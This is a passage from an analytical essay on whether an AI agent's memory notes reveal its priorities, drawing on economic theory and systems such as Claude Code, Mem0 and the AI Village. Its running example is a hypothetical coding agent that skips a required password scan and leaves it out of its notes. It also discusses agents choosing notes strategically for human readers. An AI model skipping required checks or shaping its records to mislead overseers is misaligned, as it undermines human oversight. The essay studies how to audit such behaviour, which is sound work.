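# Does what an agent chooses to remember reveal its priorities?

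## Agent memory and the two theories used to interpret it

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, for example to open files, run programs or send messages. Many agents also keep notes from one session to the next, and some choose what to write in them. Someone reading these notes may wonder what those choices reveal about the agent's priorities, meaning the relative weights that its choices give to different outcomes. This definition does not assume that the agent is conscious.

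Suppose a coding agent, while repairing a payments program, skips a scan for leaked passwords that the project's rules require before every change. At the end of the session, it saves only the command that runs the project's tests, and nothing about the skipped scan. Does this mean the agent cares more about passing tests than about safety?

The omission could mean that the agent gives safety little weight, but other explanations fit equally well. The agent's instructions may have asked only for useful commands, or it may have expected the next session to need the command but not to need to know about the skipped scan. It may have assumed that another record already showed the skipped scan, or it may have left the line out because a person might read it. All of these lead to the same memory file, so a reader can't tell from the file alone which is true. Two theories from economics help to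 work out what else a reader would need to know. Revealed preference infers what people want from what they choose, and rational inattention assumes that people have limited attention and choose which information to take in.

### Agents, harnesses and memory stores

An agent's model runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its instructions, tools, context and storage. During a session, which is one continuous stretch of work, the model draws on its context window, the text it can take in at one time. This text includes the instructions, the conversation so far and the results of tool calls. Du's (2026) survey of the field, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, treats the context window as the agent's working memory. The memory store outlasts the session and holds text or records that a later session can read. Many harnesses also keep a log, a complete record of the session that the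 agent cannot edit.

Du describes a debugging assistant that works on a large codebase for a week. Without a memory store, it relearns the directory layout every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the program on Friday. In one benchmark that Du reports, replacing an active memory with a long context window alone cut the completion rate on linked, multi-session tasks from over 80% to roughly 45%. A competent agent therefore has a reason to choose its notes with some care, which makes them worth interpreting. Du also describes a feedback loop in which the agent's decisions determine what enters the store and the stored text shapes its later decisions. A note from the fifth week may therefore reflect a note from the first week as much as the agent's current priorities.

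Either the harness or the agent may control what is kept. In harness-imposed retention, the harness applies a fixed rule, whatever the agent prefers. For example, a customer-service chatbot's harness might keep the latest twenty messages and delete everything older. *Learning What to Remember* (2026) describes earlier systems with other fixed rules, which rank memories by recency, relevance and importance, or let them fade along a curve modelled on human forgetting. In self-directed retention, the agent decides what to write, keep, change or delete. A common example is a coding assistant that has a tool for adding lines to a notes file and uses it when something seems worth keeping.

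Confusing the two can produce a false accusation. Du imagines an agent that handles fifty interactions a day while the harness periodically condenses the older history into a summary. After a week the 350 turns have gone through at least three rounds of condensing. An instruction from the first day never to call the production database directly is just the kind of rare detail that tends to disappear by the third round. Someone who opened that store would find no trace of an important safety rule and might blame the agent's values, when repeated compression accounts for the gap. (The example isn't perfectly clean. A model usually writes such summaries, so the harness sets the timing and the model picks the words. Mixed cases like this need sorting before anyone draws conclusions from them.)

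Self-directed retention is also uninformative when the agent can keep an item without giving anything up. If it can freely save every line of the session, saving the test command doesn't show that it ranks the command above anything else. Its choices can reveal a ranking only when it has a retention budget, a limit on space, tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) or effort that forces it to give up one item to keep another.

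### What "priorities" can mean

People may mean quite different things by an agent's priorities, and evidence that settles the question for one meaning can be useless for another.

An agent's "priorities" may mean the weights it is given in the task. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which an agent has to plan for three linked projects, Quince, Rue and Verbena. Verbena can release a joint result only if Quince is complete and Rue has a valid audit receipt. A wrong decision about the joint release carries half of the total penalty, and errors on Quince and Rue carry a quarter each. An agent that chooses its notes to protect the joint release is following weights that the task's designers set. Researchers can establish priorities of this kind by reading the task specification and the instructions, then checking that the notes change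 when the designers change the weights.

Or they may mean a stable disposition to choose one sort of outcome over another when both are available. The philosopher Francesco Guala argues that preferences in economics are dispositions of this kind, which depend on beliefs and could be produced by many different underlying mechanisms. This account suits language models because it lets an observer describe an agent's preferences without first determining what happens inside the model. But because these dispositions depend on beliefs, the same disposition can lead to different choices. An agent disposed to make sure skipped checks are discovered will write one down if it thinks its notes are the only record, but may leave it out if it thinks a log exists. Evidence for a disposition therefore has to include many choices, made under different budgets and from different options, and some information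 about what the agent believed each time.

The most ambitious reading is that an agent's memory reveals goals it holds across contexts. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes goals as internal states that keep a system's behaviour directed at particular ends even when something disturbs or redirects it, although the paper itself requires only the appearance of such goals. Under the stricter standard in *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a value-like disposition should influence perception, planning and action across surface variation, persist when nobody is signalling approval, and fit with the agent's other commitments. An instruction that a new prompt could replace does not qualify. Applying this standard to memory means testing whether the agent still records skipped checks when the harness, the task and the wording of the instructions change and nobody praises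 careful notes. The agent's own account of its values can't replace this test, since the same paper holds that reliable self-report is neither necessary nor sufficient.

Good conduct is weak evidence of an agent's goals, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that it gets weaker as systems become more capable. An agent may behave helpfully because doing so serves some quite different aim. By the same reasoning, an agent could fill its memory with conscientious notes because it values safety or because it has found such notes useful for something else.

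One well-known experiment can be read in very different ways. In 2023 Park and colleagues built a simulated town, Smallville, whose residents were language agents that kept running records of their experiences. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. As *AI Wellbeing* (2025) recounts, the agent met every resident, invited them and asked what activities they would like. The agents also considered their goals when deciding whether to attend to a new observation, so the goal had some influence on what the agent took from its experience. *AI Wellbeing* argues that this behaviour would be very hard to explain without mentioning the party. On theories that define desire by dispositions to act, that is strong evidence that the agent wanted to hold one. But the researchers had written the goal into the agent's description, so the party was certainly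 an assigned priority, and plausibly a disposition for as long as the description stayed in place. Someone would have to delete the line and see whether the planning continued to learn whether the agent held the goal across contexts.

### Revealed preference

Revealed preference deals with dispositions to choose. Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1938, when economists explained purchases by utility, an unobservable measure of satisfaction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposed "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and defining preference in terms of choice, without reference to mental states.

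Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) set out the reasoning in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have had a second for the same money or less, she reveals that she prefers the first. If her preferences are stable, she should not buy the second basket on another day when she could afford the first. Her purchase reveals a preference only because she could have afforded the basket she passed over.

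Samuelson's results assumed that the observer knew everything the shopper would buy at every possible price, but no one has data like that. Sydney Afriat removed the assumption in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, which he circulated in 1964 and published in 1967. He started from a finite list of observed choices and found the exact condition under which some stable utility function could have produced them. Roughly, the choices must not run in a circle, with the shopper preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A memory store is also a finite list, usually a short one, so Afriat's version is the one that applies to it.

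Most economists have not fully accepted Samuelson's view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that a psychological understanding of preference now seems to dominate in economics. In this view, a choice is evidence of a preference and can mislead like any other evidence.

Choices can mislead about preferences when the chooser did not notice every option, a problem especially relevant to notes. Caplin (2016) points out in *Measuring and Modeling Attention* that picking an orange over an apple means something different if the person never saw the apple. Standard data record that she picked the orange but not whether she noticed the apple. Caplin traces the worry to Block and Marschak, who wrote in 1960 that ordinary choice data do not separate how well a person perceives the options from how much she wants them. Similarly, the coding agent may never have noticed that it could save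 a note about the skipped scan, in which case it did not reject that note in favour of the test command.

### Rational inattention

The theory of rational inattention assumes that perception is limited. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, modelled a decision maker whose actions can depend on what she observes only through a channel with limited capacity, in the engineering sense used for telephone lines. Sims (2005), in *Rational inattention*, motivates the theory by observing that most people meet far more relevant information each day than they respond to. A person divides a single pool of capacity among everything she is uncertain about, so taking in even freely available information uses capacity she could have used elsewhere.

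The decision maker in this theory still makes mistakes, but she can partly choose which ones. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) describes a manager who sets prices without full knowledge of the market. If she watches periods of low demand most closely, her prices are accurate then and less so the rest of the time. The pattern of her errors depends on what she is trying to achieve, how uncertain each part of her environment is and how much effort attention takes. This gives reason to hope that omissions from a memory store might also be informative.

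The theory also implies that a decision maker who uses her attention well spends none of it on telling apart two situations in which she would act the same way. If the agent's next session will only adjust the colours on a web page, it will do the same work whether or not it knows that the scan was skipped. A note about the scan would be no use to that session, so leaving it out is compatible with any amount of concern for safety. If the next session will instead release the payments program to customers, knowing about the skipped scan ought to change what the agent does, and leaving out the note is much harder to reconcile with real concern for safety.

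Rational inattention also complicates the use of revealed preference. Maćkowiak and colleagues note that a change in the options can lead people to direct their attention differently, and that their choices may then break the usual consistency conditions even though they are making the best of limited attention. An agent that economises sensibly could therefore fail a simple test of its notes for consistency.

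### Why the combination fits memory

Caplin and Dean (2015) combined the two theories in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*. They asked how far apparently mistaken decisions reflect irrationality, and how far they reflect a reasonable trade-off between the cost of learning and its expected benefit. Their revealed preference test identifies every pattern of mistakes that such a trade-off could explain. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) later showed that the theories are also linked mathematically, because Caplin and Dean's central theorem is a special case of an Afriat-type condition.

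An agent that saves a note to its memory store uses space, tokens and effort now, and benefits only if the note helps it make a better decision in a later session. Caplin writes that in the standard model, information has value only through the decisions it improves, and each decision maker both produces and consumes information. For an agent with a memory store, today's session produces the information, and a later session that starts without today's context consumes it. Lin and colleagues reach nearly the same position from decision theory. They value memory for its contribution to future decisions, taking into account the resources needed to preserve, access and revise it.

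The comparison with buying information is inexact, because a buyer usually doesn't know what she will learn, whereas the coding agent may already know both facts when it decides what to save. It saves a fact so that a later session will have access to it.

A larger difficulty is that the test requires a known utility function. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy explain that classical revealed preference uses known budgets to find a utility function that fits, while Caplin and Dean's test uses a known utility function to check whether some cost of information would explain the choices. Someone examining a memory store usually wants to find the utility function, that is, the weights, and often doesn't know the costs either. When both are unknown, either low concern for safety or a high cost of writing the note could explain why it is missing. Progress depends on establishing one of them, for instance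 by imposing a known retention budget or giving the agent a task whose stakes are public.

### The order of work

This suggests examining a memory store in three steps. The first is to check each line's provenance and set aside those the harness kept or deleted by rule, because the agent did not make those choices. The second is to model what each remaining line could be worth, based on which later decisions it might improve and what resources it would use. The third is to test whether many such choices, made under different budgets, are consistent with one another. If they are badly inconsistent, the agent may have no stable priority weights to recover. Even consistent choices may reflect the agent's beliefs, the resources its notes use or habits from training, and separating these from priorities takes further evidence.

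Experiments on people and on language models then test the whole inference, especially where the experimenter set the stakes and so knows the right answer. The discussion up to this point assumes that the agent writes for its own later use. If it expects someone else to read the store, it may choose notes partly for their effect on that reader, which is called strategic retention, and the earlier conclusions need revising. The last topic is the log, a record the agent does not control. In the case of the payments program, only the log shows that the agent skipped the scan, because the memory store doesn't mention it.

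## Which memory writes count as the agent's own choices

The text of a memory store rarely shows how each line got there. The agent may have written a line unprompted or because a user asked, or a second model may have extracted it from the conversation. The first step is therefore to determine which lines the agent chose to write and what alternatives it had.

An entry is evidence of the agent's priorities if it meets four conditions:

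1. The agent could have written something else, or nothing.
2. Space or effort was scarce, so keeping this entry meant giving up another.
3. No user request or harness instruction fixed the content.
4. The reader knows which options the agent passed over.

Someone else can decide what a note contains even when the agent writes it and could have refused. The LessWrong post *The Best Lack All Conviction* describes a case from the AI Village, a project in which the organisation AI Digest has agents built on several companies' models work on shared goals. Someone in the chat told Claude Opus 4.5 that remembering a particular phrase was of the utmost importance. The agent recognised the phrase as a couplet by Yeats and gave it a section headed "CRITICAL" in its memory file. Read alongside the chat, the heading shows only that the agent tends to do what people ask, though the memory file alone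 could suggest that it cared strongly about the poem.

Instructions also vary in how much they leave to the agent. "Save the test command" leaves it nothing to decide, while "save whatever will be useful later" leaves it a lot. When an instruction is loose, I would still count what the agent selects within the instruction's limits as its own choice, but I wouldn't infer anything about its priorities from the absence of memories outside those limits.

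The last condition is usually the hardest to meet, because a memory store holds only what the agent kept. Earlier versions of the store show some of what the agent dropped, and the rest has to come from logs.

### Claude Code's auto memory and Anthropic's memory tool

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts each session with a fresh context window. People can give it standing instructions in CLAUDE.md files, and Claude also writes its own notes through a feature called auto memory. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude saves four kinds of notes: the user's role and working preferences; corrections and approaches the user has confirmed; ongoing work, deadlines and decisions; and pointers to outside information, such as an issue tracker. It skips anything it can derive from the codebase, including file paths and debugging fixes, and anything already in CLAUDE.md. Within those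 limits, Claude decides what to save based on whether it would be useful in a future conversation.

So a store with no debugging fixes is not evidence of how much the agent cares about bugs. The guidance does make the payments example slightly more informative. It gives Claude Code a reason to save the skipped scan, a fact about ongoing work that neither the code nor its version history is likely to show. It also gives a reason to leave out the test command, since a later session could probably find that in the repository. If Claude Code had saved the command and left out the scan, its instructions would be a poor explanation for the choice, though other explanations would remain.

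User requests make it harder to tell which notes Claude chose to write. When a user asks Claude to remember that the API tests need a local database, for example, Claude saves the note in the same store as the notes it chose to write, and none of the four types is reserved for requests. Users can also edit the files by hand.

Space is scarce only in the memory index, a file called MEMORY.md. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25KB of this file, whichever comes first, at the start of a session. When the index gets close to that limit, Claude gets a reminder from the harness to keep one line per entry, move detail into separate topic files, and merge or drop stale entries. A write that takes the index over the limit still succeeds, but Claude gets an error with an instruction to rewrite the file, because the next session won't load the excess. Topic files don't count toward the limit,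 and Claude opens them only when it needs them. If Claude removes a line from a crowded index, that is good evidence of its priorities when the fact is gone from memory altogether, and weaker evidence when the fact has moved to a topic file.

Claude Code also deletes session transcripts after a set period, but not memory files. A note can therefore remain after the only record of what the agent might have written instead is gone, so anyone planning this kind of analysis would need to copy the transcripts before they are deleted.

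Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a more general feature that developers can build into their own applications. It gives Claude commands to view, create, edit, delete and rename files in a memory directory. When a developer includes the tool, Anthropic's system automatically adds an instruction to the prompt for Claude to check the directory before doing anything else, record "status / progress / thoughts etc" as it works, and assume that its context might be reset at any moment.

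An agent with almost any priorities would respond to that instruction by filling its memory with progress notes. The word "thoughts" is less specific, so a note about something other than progress, such as a worry about a skipped check, is more likely to be the agent's own idea. Developers can also limit what the agent saves. Anthropic suggests a prompt line that confines notes to a chosen topic, and recommends that developers consider stripping out sensitive data before saving, capping file sizes and periodically deleting files that haven't been accessed for a long time. Any of these could remove a note the agent wanted to keep. The developer also determines whether space is scarce, since without a cap, saving a note takes only tokens and effort.

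In Claude's description of the tool, the "create" command creates or overwrites a file, and a developer may implement it either way. If it overwrites, Claude can erase an old note by reusing its filename, perhaps without choosing to.

### When a separate model picks the notes

In other designs, the agent doing the work never writes to the memory store. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory system that runs alongside a conversation. After each pair of messages, a language model reads the pair along with a summary of the conversation and ten earlier messages, and extracts candidate facts. For each candidate, the system finds the ten most similar stored memories. The model then picks one of four operations: ADD a new memory, UPDATE an old one with further detail, DELETE one that the new fact contradicts, or NOOP, which changes nothing.

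These are a model's decisions, but not those of the agent that was talking to the user. If a company runs a support agent with Mem0 attached, the store reflects the extraction model and its prompt, so every entry fails the first condition as evidence about the support agent. Developers can also specify which facts the system records, using a setting described in Mem0's *Custom instructions*.

Standard classifications can hide this difference. *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts memory management into rule-based, LLM-based and hybrid methods, which separates fixed rules from a model's judgement but doesn't identify whose judgement it was. The division in *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) is more useful here. It places Mem0 among systems that retrieve from a structured store, and reserves "agentic memory" for systems that give the agent control over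 its own memory operations.

The software version matters as well. In April 2026 the company behind Mem0 replaced the four operations with a process that only adds memories. *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains that overwriting and deleting had destroyed useful context. It also reports that the old system often ignored what the agent itself had said, such as that it had booked a flight. On benchmark questions about the assistant's side of a single session, the score rose from 46.4 to 98.2 with the new version.

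Suppose the payments agent had openly told its user that it skipped the scan. The old Mem0 might well have dropped the admission, and someone reading the store would have thought the agent had kept quiet. The new version would probably retain the admission, but a reader would learn just as little about the agent from it, because the system adds facts without deleting old ones.

### Retention trained by reinforcement learning

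Some researchers use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, to train a model to manage memory. What the model keeps may then reflect the reward the researchers chose.

*Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Memory Manager" trained to choose among Mem0's original four operations. Before training, the manager had notes about a man named Andrew who had adopted a dog, Buddy. When Andrew mentioned a second dog, Scout, the manager deleted the notes about Buddy and added one about Scout. In another conversation, a woman named Joanna described her allergies, and the manager deleted notes that she found turtles peaceful and thought having pets must be wonderful. Yan and colleagues say that in both cases the manager misread compatible facts as contradictions, and its prompt instructed it to delete whatever new facts contradicted. If so, the deletions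 in Joanna's case don't show a preference for medical facts over feelings, though they could look like one.

In one version of the training, the manager samples several candidate operations for each new fact. The system applies each candidate to the memory, and a separate Answer Agent, which doesn't change during this stage, uses the result to answer a question. Candidate *i* earns a reward *rᵢ* of 1 if the answer exactly matches the correct one and 0 if it doesn't. The algorithm then compares the candidates with one another:

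*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes operations with a positive *Aᵢ* more likely and those with a negative *Aᵢ* less likely. The training set had only 152 question-and-answer pairs, drawn from long conversations in which two people discuss their daily lives. Keeping a fact earns no reward unless it helps to answer one of those questions. A manager trained this way might drop a note about a skipped security scan simply because answering the training questions never required one.

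Memory-R1's manager is still a separate model. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Memory*, instead trained an agent to run its own memory while doing the task, so its entries can meet the first condition. Their system, AgeMem, rewards the agent for completing the task and for managing its context well, and adds a reward for managing long-term memory:

*R*(memory) = (*R*(storage) + *R*(maintenance) + *R*(relevance)) / 3

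The storage term is the share of saved entries that a language model rates as high quality, given the question and the expected answer. The relevance term is a model's score for how well the retrieved memories match the question. The maintenance term is 1 if the agent updated or deleted anything, and 0 otherwise. Yu and colleagues describe this term as a reward for "meaningful" upkeep, but deleting one trivial line earns the same reward as a careful revision.

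Before training, Qwen2.5-7B, the larger of their two models, made essentially no updates or deletions. Afterwards it averaged 0.13 updates and 0.08 deletions per episode, and its additions rose from 0.92 to 1.64. The maintenance reward may not explain all of this, since tidying memory could also help with the task. But the reward did change how the model used its memory. When the researchers trained the same starting model with a reward for only the final answer, it made 3.93 tool calls per episode, against 4.92 under the full reward, and a model that rated its stored memories for relevance gave them a lower score.

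I don't think training of this kind should disqualify an entry. All of a language model's dispositions owe something to training, and a trained habit of deleting old notes is still a disposition. But if training rewarded deletion, a deletion is poor evidence of how the agent weighs safety against speed. A reader should look up the reward, if the developer has published it, before drawing wider conclusions.

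### Appending and rewriting in the AI Village

On 25 May 2026, AI Digest gave the agents in the AI Village a day to work on their own memories. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) includes the message that explained the rules. An agent takes up to about 40 actions in a session, then receives a prompt to consolidate its memory and start a new session. Normally it appends to its memory. It must rewrite the whole memory to be shorter only if the memory has grown past a maximum length, which is uncommon.

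Appending a note shows little about an agent's priorities because it doesn't displace any old notes. Writing something down also doesn't show that the agent expects to use it. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports that the Village agents create exhaustive records and then fail to return to them. Feng and colleagues found a related gap when they tested 16 memory systems. Even the best systems acted on at most about two-thirds of the user preferences they could recall.

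When an agent's memory has plenty of room, what it leaves out reveals more about its priorities than what it records. Lack of space can't explain the omission, so if the agent noticed that it could record the fact, it judged the fact not worth a line.

A rewrite under a limit gives much better evidence. The old memory is a list of options that the agent has just had in front of it, and the limit forces some of them out. A reader can then check whether the agent could have made a particular swap. Let *L* be the maximum length, *K* the total length of the notes it kept, *k* the length of one kept note and *d* the length of one dropped note. The swap was possible if

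*K* − *k* + *d* ≤ *L*

Suppose the limit is 10,000 characters and the agent's new memory uses 9,900. The agent kept a 150-character note on code formatting and dropped a 200-character note about the skipped scan. Swapping them would have brought the total to 9,950 characters, so the agent could have kept the scan note instead. This is the same reasoning as for Samuelson's shopper. The check can miss some choices, because an agent can also shorten a long note to make it fit.

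Agents in the Village found that a rewritten memory must have at least 7,500 characters, a minimum that doesn't apply to ordinary appending. When Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to cut its memory from about 13,500 characters to about 4,000, the rewrite failed. These details come from AI Digest's summary of the day, which a language model wrote and which carries a warning about possible inaccuracies, though it quotes the agent's report of the test. An agent whose rewrite lands just above 7,500 characters may have kept its last few notes only as padding.

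A memory store from 29 May that AI Digest published shows how much the wording of the prompt matters too. Before rewriting, the agent noted that it had to keep basically all of the information, reduce redundancy and produce at least 7,500 characters. Its list of important facts not to lose included a cosmetic correction to a README file and a warning never to open the Village's own web page, where it had seen its own screen and mistaken itself for another agent stuck in a loop. An agent told to keep nearly everything has little opportunity to show that it cares more about the warning than the correction. The agent also remarked that its previous memory broke off mid-sentence, so some of the gaps in such a store may exist only because text got cut off.

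Where agents keep their notes and when they rewrite them can also make a rewrite misleading. During the May exercise, many agents moved most of their notes to GitHub repositories and kept a short internal memory that pointed to them, so a fact missing from the internal memory might still be in the repository. Zhang reports in *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs* that the same experiences produce different memories when the update schedule changes. A fair comparison between two agents therefore needs the same limit and the same schedule.

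### Coding a memory store

With these cases in mind, a reader can sort a memory store as follows. Ideally, two people do this independently and then compare results.

1. Split the store into entries of one fact each, and note the date and the version of the harness.
2. Trace each entry to the action that wrote it. Set it aside if a person, a fixed rule or a separate model made the decision.
3. Find out how full the store was at the time and what the limit was. Set the entry aside if the agent could have kept it without giving anything up.
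4. Search the conversation and the harness's instructions for anything that dictated the content, and set aside entries that merely comply.
5. List what the agent could have kept instead, using the previous version of the store and the log. Set the entry aside if neither survives.

If the records don't show whether an entry meets a condition, the entry should count as failing it. Otherwise, the memory stores with the worst records would appear to hold the most choices.

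The table applies the procedure to an imaginary batch of 100 entries from a coding agent. All the numbers are invented.

| Condition | Why entries fail | Entries that fail | Entries left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent could have written something else | 11 are automatic summaries and 7 are a user's own edits | 18 | 82 |
| Space or effort was scarce | The agent appended them while the file was well below its limit | 47 | 35 |
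| No request or instruction fixed the content | Users asked for 9, and a project template required 5 | 14 | 21 |
| The reader knows the passed-over options | No earlier version or log survives | 9 | 12 |

Checking the conditions in a different order would change the number that fail at each stage but not the final 12. Those 12 come from sessions in which the store was nearly full and someone had kept good records, so they aren't a random sample of the agent's notes and may not show how the agent chooses when it has more room.

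The note with the test command from the payments project would probably be among the 47, since a single line in an almost empty file takes up almost no space. The skipped scan would not appear in the table, because the agent never wrote an entry about it. The analysis can include it only as an option the agent passed over, and only if a log shows that the agent knew it had skipped the scan.

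## Modelling what a retained item is worth to the agent

An agent loses little by dropping a note it would not use in any later session, so interpreting a choice requires estimating what each option was worth, including those the agent did not choose.

### Value as avoided loss

Lin and colleagues define the value of a memory as the loss it helps later decisions avoid:

V∗(M) = R∗(∅) − R∗(M)

M is the content of the memory store, and ∅ is an empty store. R∗ is the risk, meaning the average loss when a later session makes the best decisions it can with that store. Calculating the risk takes four ingredients:

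- the tasks the later session may face, and how likely each one is
- the loss from each wrong decision
- what the session can see without the memory, such as the current code
- the ways of deciding that are open to the session, given its tools and abilities

Lin and colleagues use losses defined by the task. To study an agent's priorities, a reader would replace those losses with the agent's own weights, which would then be the only part of the model that describes what the agent cares about.

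### The plan example

Lin and colleagues' three linked projects illustrate the calculation. As before, errors carry weights of 1/4 for Quince, 1/4 for Rue and 1/2 for Verbena's joint release, which needs both Quince's completion and Rue's audit receipt. Each of these two conditions has an independent one-half chance of holding, and the next session must make one decision about each project.

| What the session knows | Risk on Quince | Risk on Rue | Risk on Verbena | Total risk | Value of the memory |
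| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 0 |
| Whether Quince is complete | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| The full history | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 |

With an empty store, the session can only guess about Quince and Rue, and each guess is wrong half the time. For Verbena, its best choice is to hold the release, which is wrong only in the one case out of four where both conditions are met.

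A note about Quince removes the risk on Quince but doesn't reduce the risk on Verbena. If Quince is incomplete, the agent knows that holding the release is right. If Quince is complete, the right decision depends on a receipt the agent knows nothing about, so it will be wrong half the time. Overall, it still gets Verbena wrong one time in four.

These figures are for a session that makes the best possible use of what it has. Lin and colleagues also consider a poor reader, which applies the release rules when it has both facts and otherwise uses a default plan that treats everything as incomplete. Given only the note about Quince, this reader produces the same plan as it would with an empty store, so its risk stays at 3/8. The note's realised value is therefore 0, even though the note contains enough to get Quince right. An agent that knows its later sessions behave like this has no reason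 to save the note.

The example also shows that one choice may reveal little. If the agent has room for only one of the two facts, the receipt note is worth more than the Quince note by half the difference between the weights on Rue and Quince, and the weight on Verbena cancels out. An agent that kept the Quince note would show that it weighs errors on Quince at least as heavily as errors on Rue, but nothing about how it weighs the joint release, which carries the largest penalty. Either note alone would be worth nothing to an agent that cared only about the joint release.

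### A rule for single notes

The full calculation soon becomes unmanageable, since 20 candidate notes allow more than a million different stores. If the notes don't affect one another's usefulness, though, a reader can value each one separately:

value = *w* × *q* × *d*

Here *w* is the loss if the agent needs the fact in a later session and doesn't have it, and *q* is the chance that it will need the fact then. *d* is the share of the loss that the agent could not avoid by rereading another source, such as the code or a log. It is 1 when no other source exists and 0 when the agent could always find the fact elsewhere without effort.

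The rule is a special case of Lin and colleagues' comparison between storing a fact and storing only a way to find it. It assumes that storing and reading use no resources and that the agent correctly uses any fact it has. In one of their examples, an agent has room for one of two facts. In a later session, it will need the first with probability 0.9, at a loss of 1 if it can't get it, and the second with probability 0.1, at a loss of 100. A search for a fact that wasn't stored fails half the time. Storing the first fact is therefore worth 0.9 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.45 and storing the second is worth 0.1 × 100 × 0.5 = 5, so an agent that kept whatever it used most would keep the less valuable fact.

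Both *q* and *d* are hard to estimate. The agent has to forecast *q* before it knows what the next task will be. *Learning What to Remember* measured how much this matters by ranking the messages in each of 479 long chat histories and keeping the top 30%. Ranking by similarity to the later question kept 98% of the messages containing the evidence for the answer. Ranking by similarity to the topic of the current session, which is all an agent could have used at the time, kept 29%, about as many as random selection would. A learned combination of four cues kept 77%. When a useful fact is missing from a store, a bad forecast is therefore a serious alternative explanation to low concern.

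Lin and colleagues' experiments give a rough estimate of *d*. They had a model write short notes on a long conversation before it saw the questions, then measured how much the notes helped with and without a search of the original conversation. On LongMemEval-S, a set of 500 such histories, the notes raised one model's score from 0.08 to 0.39 when it couldn't search and from 0.41 to 0.60 when it could. The benefit with search was about 60% of the benefit without it, so *d* is about 0.6. The same calculation for LoCoMo, another set of long conversations, gives only about an eighth.

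Even a complete log doesn't bring *d* down to zero if searching it is slow or resource-intensive. A different paper, also called *Learning What to Remember*, models this directly. Its agent can recover a dropped memory only with a delay and a penalty, which it incurs at the later step when it needs the memory.

### The running example

In the payments project, the agent has skipped the scan for leaked passwords and has room in its memory for one more line. The numbers below are invented.

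| Candidate note | *w* | *q* | *d* | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Command that runs the tests | 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.8 |
| The agent skipped the safety scan | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.0 |

Without the command, the next session wastes time working out how to run the tests, while a session that releases the program without the note about the scan might expose a password to the public. The agent considers the second outcome five times as bad, but almost every session runs the tests, and there is only a one-in-ten chance that the next one will release the program. The agent therefore keeps the command and drops the note, so anyone who read its memory as a list of what it cares about most would get the order backwards.

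Small changes in the agent's beliefs reverse the choice. If the next session could find the command in the repository half the time, the command would be worth 0.9, and the agent should keep the note about the scan instead. It should also keep the note if the chance of a release rises above 18%. With the original beliefs, the agent would keep the command unless it weighted the skipped scan more than nine times as heavily, so this choice alone sets only a loose upper limit on *w*. Estimating *w* properly takes many choices.

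### What the rule leaves out

The plan example breaks the rule's main assumption. The note about Quince and the note about Rue's receipt are each worth 1/8 alone, but together they are worth 3/8 because the agent needs both in the session to decide on the release. Valuing them separately would give a total of only 1/4. For two notes that record the same fact, valuing them separately would overstate the total, since the second adds nothing to the first.

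Some notes are useful only because they help a session find other information. Lin and colleagues imagine an archive of four unlabelled records, one of which contains the answer to a yes-or-no question. A note with that record's address lets the session find the answer in one read, instead of the two and a half a search would take on average, even though the address reveals nothing about the answer. If the session can make only one read, the note cuts its error rate from 3/8 to zero. In the payments project, a line such as "scan results are in the build log" lowers *d* for every fact in that log, though the line might look trivial.

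The rule also leaves out mistakes in using a stored fact. Lin and colleagues give the example of a fact that a later session will need one time in a hundred, with a loss of 1,000 if the session needs it and doesn't have it. Storing the fact carries a loss of 1, while relying on a search that fails one time in five carries an average loss of about 2.1. If the session would misuse the stored copy one time in five, the average loss from storing rises to 3, and the agent should rely on the search instead.

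Notes also vary in length, so a long note has to be worth more than a short one to justify the space it takes up. *MEMAUDIT* (2026) presents a method for finding the best store within a fixed storage budget, given a list of candidate memories and the later queries. The candidates include different forms of the same item, such as the raw text, an extracted fact or a summary. The payments agent might likewise have fitted both notes in by shortening them.

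How far ahead the agent looks can matter as much as its weights. Suppose memory is tight today but will have plenty of room tomorrow. If the agent leaves out the test command, the next session loses 2 working it out and can then save it, so the omission costs about 2 however many sessions follow. If the agent leaves out the note that the scan was skipped, later sessions can't recover that fact if the memory store is their only source. If each of the next ten sessions has a one-in-ten chance of being the release, there is a 65% chance that the release falls among them, and leaving out the note costs 6.5 on average. Over just the next session, it costs 1 on average. An agent that looks ten sessions ahead should therefore keep the note about the scan, while an agent with the same weights that looks only one session ahead should keep the command.

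Sometimes the agent can't give *q* a single value. If it thinks the chance of a release is somewhere between 5% and 30%, the note about the scan could be worth anything from 0.5 to 3. An agent that guards against the worst case would keep the note, because it could lose 3 by dropping the note but only 1.8 by dropping the command. A less cautious agent with the same weights might keep the command. Lin and colleagues show that when the probabilities of later tasks are uncertain in this way, two memories may have no single correct ranking until someone chooses a rule for handling the uncertainty.

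A note can even prompt the action that makes it useful. An agent that opened the project to adjust some colours might read about the skipped scan and run it straight away. In that case, an estimate of the note's usefulness based only on the chance of a release would be too low.

### When working out the value takes effort

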